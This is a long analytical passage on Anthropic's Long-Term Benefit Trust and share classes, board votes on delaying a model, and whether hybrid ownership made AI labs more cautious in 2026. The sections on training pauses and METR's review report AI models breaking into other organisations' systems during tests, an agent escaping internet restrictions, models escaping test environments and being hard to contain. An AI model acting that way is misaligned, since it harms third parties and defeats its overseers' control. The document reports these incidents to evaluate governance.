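Anthropic's founders wanted some of the company's directors to be chosen by people who gain nothing from its profits. In 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose five trustees would choose a growing share of the board. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) are allowed to put the public first, but stockholders can normally replace them for doing so. A director chosen by the trustees can vote to delay a model with less fear that investors will replace her.

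At Larch, this would mean Ben picks some of the directors while Ana still receives the profits. How much this helps strangers depends on how many directors he picks and whether anyone can take that power away from him.

### The 2023 design

According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain major acts by the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force just before the listing: handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to object, but no power to block the act themselves. Neither example covers the ordinary release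 of a model to customers.

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as a founder's grandchildren, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which the trustees manage to achieve a purpose, and humanity can't sue them if they neglect it. Morley and colleagues explained that the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could large enough groups of long-standing stockholders, whose influence the Trust is supposed to offset.

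The design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment, and a company trying something new has reason to keep the ability to change it. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who fear that guardians with too much power will harm both investors and the mission, see the stockholders' power as a strength of Anthropic's design. Fortune (2026) reports that in their paper they consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, whose investors have no such power.

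*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* took the opposite view of the same provision, objecting that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Which side is right depends on the threshold. If 70% of Larch's stockholders could abolish Ben's power, a few big investors might do it quickly. If 95% had to agree, a single holder with 6% could protect him by refusing. Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth.

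The Trust was also slow to fill the board seats it was entitled to. By February 2026 the board had grown to seven directors, and the Trust had the right to elect four of them. It filled the fourth seat in April by appointing Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and loops found that the Trust still hadn't replaced him by early October. During those months its appointees made up half of a six-member board, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties.

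### Five classes of stock

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies totaled about $119.5 billion. The prospectus it filed in October describes five classes of stock, which divide votes and profits differently.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
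| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | The election and removal of most directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

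General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on these matters however many new shares Anthropic issues. According to Lichtenberg, each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, these Class A shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, so the founders' share of the profits is much smaller than their share of the votes.

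Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure is unusual because the founders' votes come from a share with no economic value, so the founders can give away nearly all their other stock and still control the general vote.

Amazon and Google, by contrast, have a lot of stock and no votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%. They may still have influence through contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets that are redacted in the published contract. A delay that reduced Anthropic's sales could therefore reduce its funding too. Zinner cautions that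 having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. The listing also gave Anthropic some financial leeway, since it expects to raise about $117 billion after expenses and has $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from the end of September.

The employees' share class has attracted less attention than the founders', but it may matter as much. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Anthropic's staff could therefore use a vote where OpenAI's staff, who had none in 2023, got their way by threatening to leave. Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they join a rival, but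 the stock has no monetary value, so losing it wouldn't cost them money.

### Who chooses the seven directors

News reports seem to disagree about who elects the board. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters article, reports that the Trust elects four directors and stockholders elect three. Ortutay, writing for the Associated Press, reports that each elects three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but no one can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay reports the founders will probably control.

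Both describe the same arrangement, in which the Trust's share elects four directors but one of the four also needs the committee's approval. Zinner, who used the final prospectus, counts the seats this way, and Anthropic's statement that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" its directors allows for the exception. In practice, the Trust can fill three seats on its own, the founders can fill three through their majority of the general vote, and the seventh director needs approval from both the Trust and the committee.

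A Nasdaq exemption allows a founder to sit on that committee. Listed companies normally need independent directors to handle nominations, but a "controlled company", where one holder can elect most of the board, does not. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. The Trust's majority on paper therefore legally allows a founder to help decide whether the Trust gets its fourth director.

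The split protects Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, the founders could supply the shareholder votes needed to end that status, but they would need a fourth director to pass the board resolution. A hostile buyer would need the founders' help to get either the votes or the resolution.

### A vote on delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and the tests give a worrying but ambiguous result. The three directors the Trust freely chose want six more months of testing, while the three elected through the founders' share want to release the model now. The prospectus didn't make clear who has the final say on a release, so the decision might not reach the board, but suppose it does and a simple majority of directors settles it.

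The seventh director then has the deciding vote, and if she votes to wait, the delay passes four to three. The founders can't reverse it by replacing directors, because their share gives them no power over the Trust's three directors. The committee can stop the Trust from removing the seventh director, but under the arrangement Ortutay describes, it can't remove her on its own.

If she votes for release, the Trust loses by the same margin. It can try to remove her, but the committee can refuse. Replacing its other three directors would not help, since they already agree with it. The trustees can advise Anthropic's executives to wait, or resign in protest, but they have no legal way left to stop the release.

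The Trust's power to dismiss directors is more useful when one of its own three directors disagrees with it. Suppose the seventh director wants to delay a model's release, but one of the Trust's three joins the founders' side, and the board votes four to three to release the model. The Trust can replace that director without anyone's consent, and a second vote would then favour delay. This works only if the trustees learn of the danger early enough for the second vote to happen before the release, which could be the morning after the first vote.

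An empty seventh seat would leave the board tied three to three. A proposal to delay normally fails on a tie, so the release would go ahead if the executives already had the authority to make it. If the listed company has kept the old rule on ties, Dario Amodei would decide. The committee could keep the seat empty by rejecting everyone the Trust nominated.

If Mowshowitz is right about the employees' votes, the founders could respond to a vote to delay by asking staff to help them overrule the Trust. They would presumably then have to change the board and hold another vote, and a six-month delay might be over by then. Because reversing the first vote takes time, whoever wins it has the advantage.

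The founders could also be the more cautious side. They left OpenAI in 2020 and have built their company's reputation on safety, while the Trust's directors include Reed Hastings, Netflix's co-founder. If the founders wanted to delay a model and the other directors didn't, the founders would hardly need a vote. They run the company, so they could keep testing, and the board would have to order them to release the model. The Trust therefore matters when the founders don't want to wait, and then it needs the support of the seventh director, whom the founders can help to choose.

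### When the founders disagree or leave

The Founder LLC owns the founders' share, and a majority of its members decides how to vote it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the Class A vote in proportion. Suppose Class A stockholders split 70% to 30% over a candidate for the board. The founders' 50.1% would split the same way, and the candidate would win with 70% of the total. A deadlock among the founders thus gives public stockholders real power, but only over general matters, and it wouldn't directly affect a board vote on releasing a model.

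Seven people rarely deadlock on a yes-or-no question, but if one left, the other six could. Founders lose their place in the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares, or do something that counts as "cause" for removal. Giving shares away has much less effect, and Lichtenberg calculates that founders could give away 98% of their stock and keep their say. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei would also have some extra votes in a deadlock, because two charities that own Anthropic stock have given him the irrevocable right to vote it.

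The founders' share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to the Reuters account, successors count towards that number and a transition period follows, so founder control could outlast the founders' own careers. The board would then divide into three groups, each serving a three-year term. An investor who wanted the stockholders' three seats might have to win elections over several years, and would still hold a minority of the board.

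The Trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, because the founders would no longer have a majority of the general vote or control of the nominating committee. If so, it may be decades before the Trust is at its strongest, and Anthropic expects AI to become dangerous much sooner.

### Who the trustees are

Zinner explains that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Letting trustees choose their successors stops investors or founders from filling the Trust with allies, but it also leaves voters and users no way to replace a trustee who does the job badly. A trustee who often objects also needs the other trustees' goodwill to keep the seat each year.

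Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic listed its shares. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined them. Kahn (2026) reported in October that Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had also joined. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

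Cuéllar's move to Anthropic weakens the best argument for the Trust, which is that its members have no financial stake in the company. Trustees own no stock, so they lose no money from a delay. But a trustee who might want a well-paid job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee. Anthropic could remove the doubt for future trustees by making them wait a few years before working there.

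None of the four trustees is an AI safety researcher by profession. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was one, but he has since joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke can probably tell whether a candidate would make a good director, but he is less well placed to judge whether an odd test result justifies a six-month delay.

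That may not matter much, because judging test results isn't the trustees' job. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can influence a release only through their advice and their choice of directors, so the directors' technical knowledge matters more than the trustees'. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan comes from an industry that tests its products for years before selling them. Both will depend on Anthropic's executives for much of what they know, which gives the executives real control over many decisions that formally belong to the board.

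Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who object to what the company is doing can only respond by replacing directors, which is slow and difficult, and that their power may not reach most of the board. The rule on the seventh seat supports his point. But he understates what three directors can do. They can ask for test results, insist on a discussion and record their objections, and they need to persuade only one more director to win a vote. Executives who expect questions from three people they can't dismiss may run the extra tests without a vote.

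### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

In October 2026 Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a new Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price they were worth about $70 billion. Kahn reports that the fund will give money to philanthropic organisations and may also support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation. The fund is separate from the Trust, and its shares don't normally carry voting rights.

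The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, both controls OpenAI and holds a large charitable endowment in its stock. Anthropic's trustees don't have to choose between a safer release and a bigger charitable budget, but they can freely fill only three of seven board seats, while the Foundation can fill every seat on OpenAI's board.

The founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. At the offer price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a founder who kept the promise would have about $4 billion left. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each founder's stake would lose about $2 billion, but only about $400 million of that would come from the shares they planned to keep.

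The pledges weaken the founders' motive to hurry, but perhaps by less than their size suggests. A founder who plans to fight particular diseases with the other $16 billion may mind losing part of it, much as the OpenAI Foundation's directors may mind losing money for their grants. A pledge is also weaker than a nonprofit's ban on distributing profits, unless someone other than the founders can enforce the pledge. The pledges also don't remove other reasons for speed, such as ambition or a belief that humanity is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

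### What the listing made public

For three years, people outside Anthropic had to judge the Trust largely from the company's own descriptions of it. In early October 2026, loops could only presume that some large majority of stockholders could dissolve the Trust, and noted that a separate voting agreement might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus. Their publication resolves much of the older complaint about secrecy, but it came after the company had reached a valuation of $965 billion under rules the public couldn't read.

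Gadinis thinks the pressure to disclose more could be as powerful as the other safeguards in Anthropic's structure. He told Ortutay that investors will ask questions and that the company will answer partly because it wants their trust. Such pressure should work well for dangers that could hurt the share price, such as a lawsuit or a ban on a model, but stockholders have little reason to ask about harm that doesn't affect the company.

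The Trust itself did not have to make public filings before the listing, according to loops. Stockholders can now read how the seven directors get their seats, but they may never learn that the trustees wanted a delay and lost.

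## What AI companies did when safety was costly

A legal form makes an AI company safer if it leads the company to give up money or speed that an ordinary owner would have kept. A case is evidence of this only if the company lost more by being cautious than it gained, and the people who guard its mission had a part in the decision. At OpenAI, those people are the Foundation's directors, especially its Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, they are the trustees and the directors those trustees elect.

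Suppose Ben delays Larch's March release by six months for tests, at a cost to the firm of $400,000. Ana would have waited too if a faulty release would have lost the firm $500,000 of business, so in that case the delay is no evidence about who should control Larch. But if the firm would have lost only $100,000, because strangers would bear most of the harm, Ana would have released in March. The delay is then evidence for Ben's control, unless the chief executive would have insisted on it whoever was in charge.

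Outsiders can rarely check the second condition. A board can influence executives without intervening, so a case with no recorded intervention is still some evidence for the ownership form, though weak. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, asked the world to judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce loss-of-control risk to an acceptable level.

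### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking |
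| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | The same |
| Anthropic, after July's incidents | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for most of the training; some was still on hold on 1 September | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Less than two weeks | An agent in training got past internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot |

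The pauses were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, but gives no dollar figure. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic had less staff time for building things to sell, because it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

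But an ordinary owner would have done some of this too. A company whose models break into other firms' computers risks lawsuits and a ban, and both developers were preparing to go public. Both also needed to keep their researchers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, and quotes the head of an AI safety nonprofit who thought more would have left without a pause.

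A shortage of computing power may also have made slowing down more attractive. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a joint slowdown with rival labs. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported.

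OpenAI had also promised to do something like this. Its Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules for dangerous capabilities, said OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July. OpenAI came fairly close to keeping that promise. In August it kept many Astra projects paused and let others continue under its strictest controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the Critical level, and by 11 September OpenAI had launched it. The release was therefore a few weeks late at most, which matters in a close race but is a small sacrifice compared with shelving the model.

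September's pause is better evidence of restraint. The agent had reached a chatbot, which is much less alarming than breaking into a company, and an ordinary owner might have fixed the gap and stopped only the affected run. OpenAI at first stopped only that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, because it had argued that training was safe on the assumption that they couldn't reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed training only after barring internet access, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. OpenAI later said the pause had set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

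These cases fall short on the second condition. OpenAI's August account describes the pause as the company's decision and doesn't mention the Foundation or its committee, which can halt releases. Nolan's account of Anthropic's pauses doesn't mention the Trust. Either body may have pressed for caution in private, but the executives had enough reasons to act without that pressure.

The comparison with ordinary corporations is more favourable to the hybrids. Anthropic was only the second leading lab to reveal a pause, so neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had announced one by early September. Meta had, however, reported that its models had escaped from test environments. The two corporations may have been less careful, but they may also have had less to repair, or have paused without announcing it.

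A company's silence is poor evidence that it hasn't paused work, as Anthropic's conduct shows. In mid-August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 1 September, it disclosed that it had stopped some testing and training after July's incidents. Most of that work, which OODA Loop lists, had resumed by then.

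### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is the clearest case of a hybrid turning down money. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, but Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the supply-chain risk designation that followed also threatened its sales to military contractors.

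In August, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

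An owner interested only in profit would probably have signed. Refusing may have pleased customers and staff who dislike military work, but it is hard to believe that anyone expected this commercial benefit to outweigh the harm from a fight with the federal government. The case therefore meets the first condition better than the pauses do.

It is unclear whether the Trust influenced the refusal. Dario Amodei was the public face of it, and the Pentagon's technology chief responded by calling him a liar with a "God-complex". Nothing published shows the trustees or their directors encouraging him. The Trust may have helped by making it harder for investors to replace a board that backed him. Mark Zuckerberg has similar protection at Meta, though, because he holds a majority of the votes.

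Staff can also push an ordinary corporation to make a similar sacrifice. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The hybrid form is also unlikely to explain Anthropic's refusal, since OpenAI has that form too and did not visibly resist.

Anthropic's refusal was also narrower than it may sound. The company has done a good deal of military work. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude there, but that using it in the strike would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

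### Promises the companies loosened

In the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. The new policy had no such binding commitment. Anthropic had the same leaders, trustees and charter for both decisions, so its corporate form alone can't explain why it refused the Pentagon's terms but dropped the pause commitment.

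Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the board was to approve any changes in consultation with the Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the trustees were consulted and either supported the change or failed to prevent it.

In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its safety rules by adding a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would still keep its protections stricter than the competitor's. This exception makes the rules weakest when competition is most intense, which is when a profit-seeking owner would most want to relax them.

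Both companies can defend these changes on safety grounds, as Ben could when he raced a reckless rival. But a promise to pause is hard to keep mainly when rivals keep going, so dropping it whenever they do removes most of its value. The people charged with protecting a safety mission can sincerely approve of dropping it for the same reason investors would, which is to keep up with rivals.

In July 2023 OpenAI made a safety promise that would have been expensive to keep even without competitors. It said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which would work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received close to that amount. By then both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike,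 had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. During those months OpenAI's nonprofit had more legal power over the company than it has now, and investors' returns were still capped, but neither provision secured the promised computing power for the team.

Ordinary corporations did no better at keeping their promises. In July 2026, a review panel found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four had also retreated from earlier bans on military uses of their models. The hybrid form made no apparent difference on these two measures.

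### What METR and the companies' staff reported

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic withheld some evidence from the public version, and that evidence led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

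A more cautious company might have slowed down until it could make a better argument. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic but weak evidence against the hybrid form, because an ordinary corporation might have produced a worse report or refused to let METR see the withheld evidence. The review is evidence against treating a safety mission as a substitute for checking. According to METR, Anthropic's models stayed safe largely because of what they couldn't yet do, and that protection shrinks with every new model.

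A month later, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The companies had struggled to contain or control some of these models in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

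Holding back a finished model from customers may be a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because the company can still use the model to write code and run experiments, and so build the next one sooner. The public would be safer from misuse, but the model could still escape, as one did at OpenAI in July. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. If either company gives up a model that it could have sold for billions of dollars, that will be much stronger evidence than two weeks without reinforcement learning.

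Critics outside the companies doubt that this will happen. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement condemning the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Safety scores for hybrids and ordinary corporations

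Outside ratings allow a more systematic comparison than individual episodes do. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of powerful AI, asked seven independent experts to grade nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for dangers to humanity as a whole), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The experts used public documents and information that the companies supplied. Scores are on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

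| Company | Form | Rank | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 1 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | 2 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 3 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 4 | Between 0.65 and 2.01 | Pass |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | 7 | 0.65 | F |

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives xAI's. Meta's range follows from its rank. The other four companies were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed.

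The two hybrids, Anthropic and OpenAI, came first and second, as their supporters would predict. But OpenAI's score was closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's. The panel also judged some companies without a hybrid form to be much more careful than others. Google DeepMind beat xAI by 1.36 points, about twice Anthropic's 0.65-point lead over Google DeepMind.

Companies' rankings can also change quickly with little change in their legal form. In this edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, two years after giving up its benefit corporation status. Changes in published policies and willingness to share information probably explain more of these movements than corporate law does.

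Two features of the index may inflate the hybrids' scores. First, governance is one of the six areas graded, so a company may gain points for having a trust or a nonprofit parent before there is any evidence that it helps. Second, the panel can grade companies only on the information available to it. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of eight companies returned the institute's survey for the previous edition. A company founded to promote safety has more reason to publish its procedures, whether or not it follows them more faithfully. eWEEK cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

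A narrower rating, by the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, gave a different result. It assessed what companies had published about how they would respond if a model went rogue, and Meta and Anthropic scored lowest, according to ZURB. Anthropic can therefore rank first or near the bottom, depending on which documents the graders read. Neither rating measures how much profit a company gave up, so both are indirect evidence on whether ownership matters.

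### Founders who chose their own constraints

Even a large and reliable difference in conduct would not show that the legal form caused it, because the people who set up the hybrids were already unusually worried about AI. Suppose Ana runs an ordinary company and tests each product for one month. Ben, who worries more about harm to strangers, founds a nonprofit-controlled company and tests for six. The five extra months may come from the legal form, Ben's character, or both. To separate them, we would need to see how long Ben would test at an ordinary company. If he tested for five months there, the legal form would account for only one of the extra months.

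Researchers had thousands of nursing homes to study, so they could compare homes with similar patients in similar places. The AI industry has only two leading hybrids. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a few dozen people who knew one another chose both forms for related reasons, so the two are not independent cases.

Google DeepMind is probably the closest thing to Ben in an ordinary company. Its founders also worried early about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, and that Google had refused. One founder, Shane Legg, signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which AI company staff asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence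 lab, also signed it, according to SmarterX.

Google DeepMind's score is only slightly below OpenAI's, which suggests that leaders concerned about safety can achieve a lot without a hybrid form. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and they disclosed pauses in training when Google DeepMind had not done so. One case can't settle the question, particularly when the company has a rich parent whose main business is advertising. Google's wealth may let DeepMind be patient, or its search business may push DeepMind to hurry.

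Comparing one company before and after a change in its legal structure doesn't help much either. OpenAI's nonprofit lost some of its power over the company in October 2025, and OpenAI paused training for the first time the following summer. Its models had become far more dangerous in between, which would have alarmed almost any owner, so the pause doesn't show that weaker nonprofit control made the company more careful.

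Better data also wouldn't fully separate the effects of a company's legal form from those of its founders, because a trust or nonprofit parent works through the people who run it, and founders have a say in choosing them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought this might preserve the company's mission but also raised questions about the trustees' independence.

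A mission can also attract staff who share the founders' worries, and they may insist on caution that the trustees never asked for. Part of the value of nonprofit or public-benefit ownership could be that it helps recruit such people and reassures them that the company will keep to its mission. An outside observer would see only that the employees were careful, and would probably credit the founders.

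Disagreements between the guardians and the founders would be the most informative cases. OpenAI's board tried to overrule a founder in November 2023 and lost, though the dispute may not have been about safety. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly overruled its founders, so nobody has yet seen how the Trust works without the founders' goodwill.

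## Whether hybrids combine private and public strengths or lose both

Supporters of hybrids think they combine the strengths of private and public ownership, and critics think they lose both.

### The two arguments

The argument that hybrids combine both strengths has four premises:

1. Investors will supply sums that donors can't, in return for a share of the profits.
2. Investors who want returns, and rivals who want customers, push managers to control costs and build good products.
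3. The profitable choice is usually safe enough, and profit and safety conflict in only a few decisions.
4. In those few, a body with no stake in the profits will notice the danger, want the safer choice and get its way.

Anthropic's listing supports the first premise, since investors paid a high price for shares in a company whose board they don't control. But they may have paid it because they expected the trust to cost them very little. The record of foundation-owned companies supports the second. Hwang and Lund think this is because mixed forms suit businesses with high margins and heavy research costs, especially where inefficient companies lose customers and staff to competitors. Frontier AI has the research costs and the competition, but OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025, so it didn't yet have the margins.

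Even if the third premise is true, it may not help much, because someone has to recognise the exceptional decision when it comes up. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into another company during a test, before there was a release to approve. The fourth premise is the weakest, because the guardians have to succeed at three separate things.

The argument that hybrids lose both strengths also has four steps:

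1. Investors' pressure for profit survives, because the company needs more of their money.
2. Shareholders lose the power to replace bad managers.
3. No voter or minister gains that power.
4. The people in charge therefore answer to nobody, and may be wasteful, reckless or both.

Anthropic concedes the second step. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the company warns in its registration statement that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. But this problem isn't specific to companies with a mission. Meta's shareholders have it too, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. The third step is too strong for OpenAI, where two attorneys general have some power over the nonprofit, but it is nearly true for Anthropic.

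The first two steps also conflict. Investors who can demand a launch by threatening to withhold money can demand lower costs in the same way, so if they still have that power, they should impose some cost discipline too. The critics need a source of pressure for speed but not thrift, which could be staff and cloud-computing suppliers. Both gain from rapid growth if they own stock, and from lavish spending because the money goes to them.

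### One delay, with illustrative figures

The following figures are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has finished a model. Delaying the release for more tests would cost the company $10 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could delay releasing a model at a cost of $10 billion, and the delay would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 trillion in harm. Removing that risk is worth $100 billion on average, ten times the cost of the delay. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own share of the benefit is a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. Because that is less than the $10 billion cost, an owner interested only in profit would release the model without the delay.

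The remaining $99 billion of benefit goes to outsiders. In a hybrid, a mission-holder, such as a trust or a foundation's board, is supposed to take it into account. Let w be the weight the mission-holder gives to a dollar of harm to outsiders, compared with a dollar of the company's value. Let e be its chance of prevailing in a dispute. Suppose the executives prefer a compromise to a fight, so they count outside harm at the mission-holder's weight, scaled down by its chance of winning. The company then delays if:

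1 + 99 × w × e ≥ 10

So w × e has to be at least 9/99, or about 0.09. If the mission-holder counts a dollar of outside harm as 50 cents, w is 0.5 and e has to be at least 18%.

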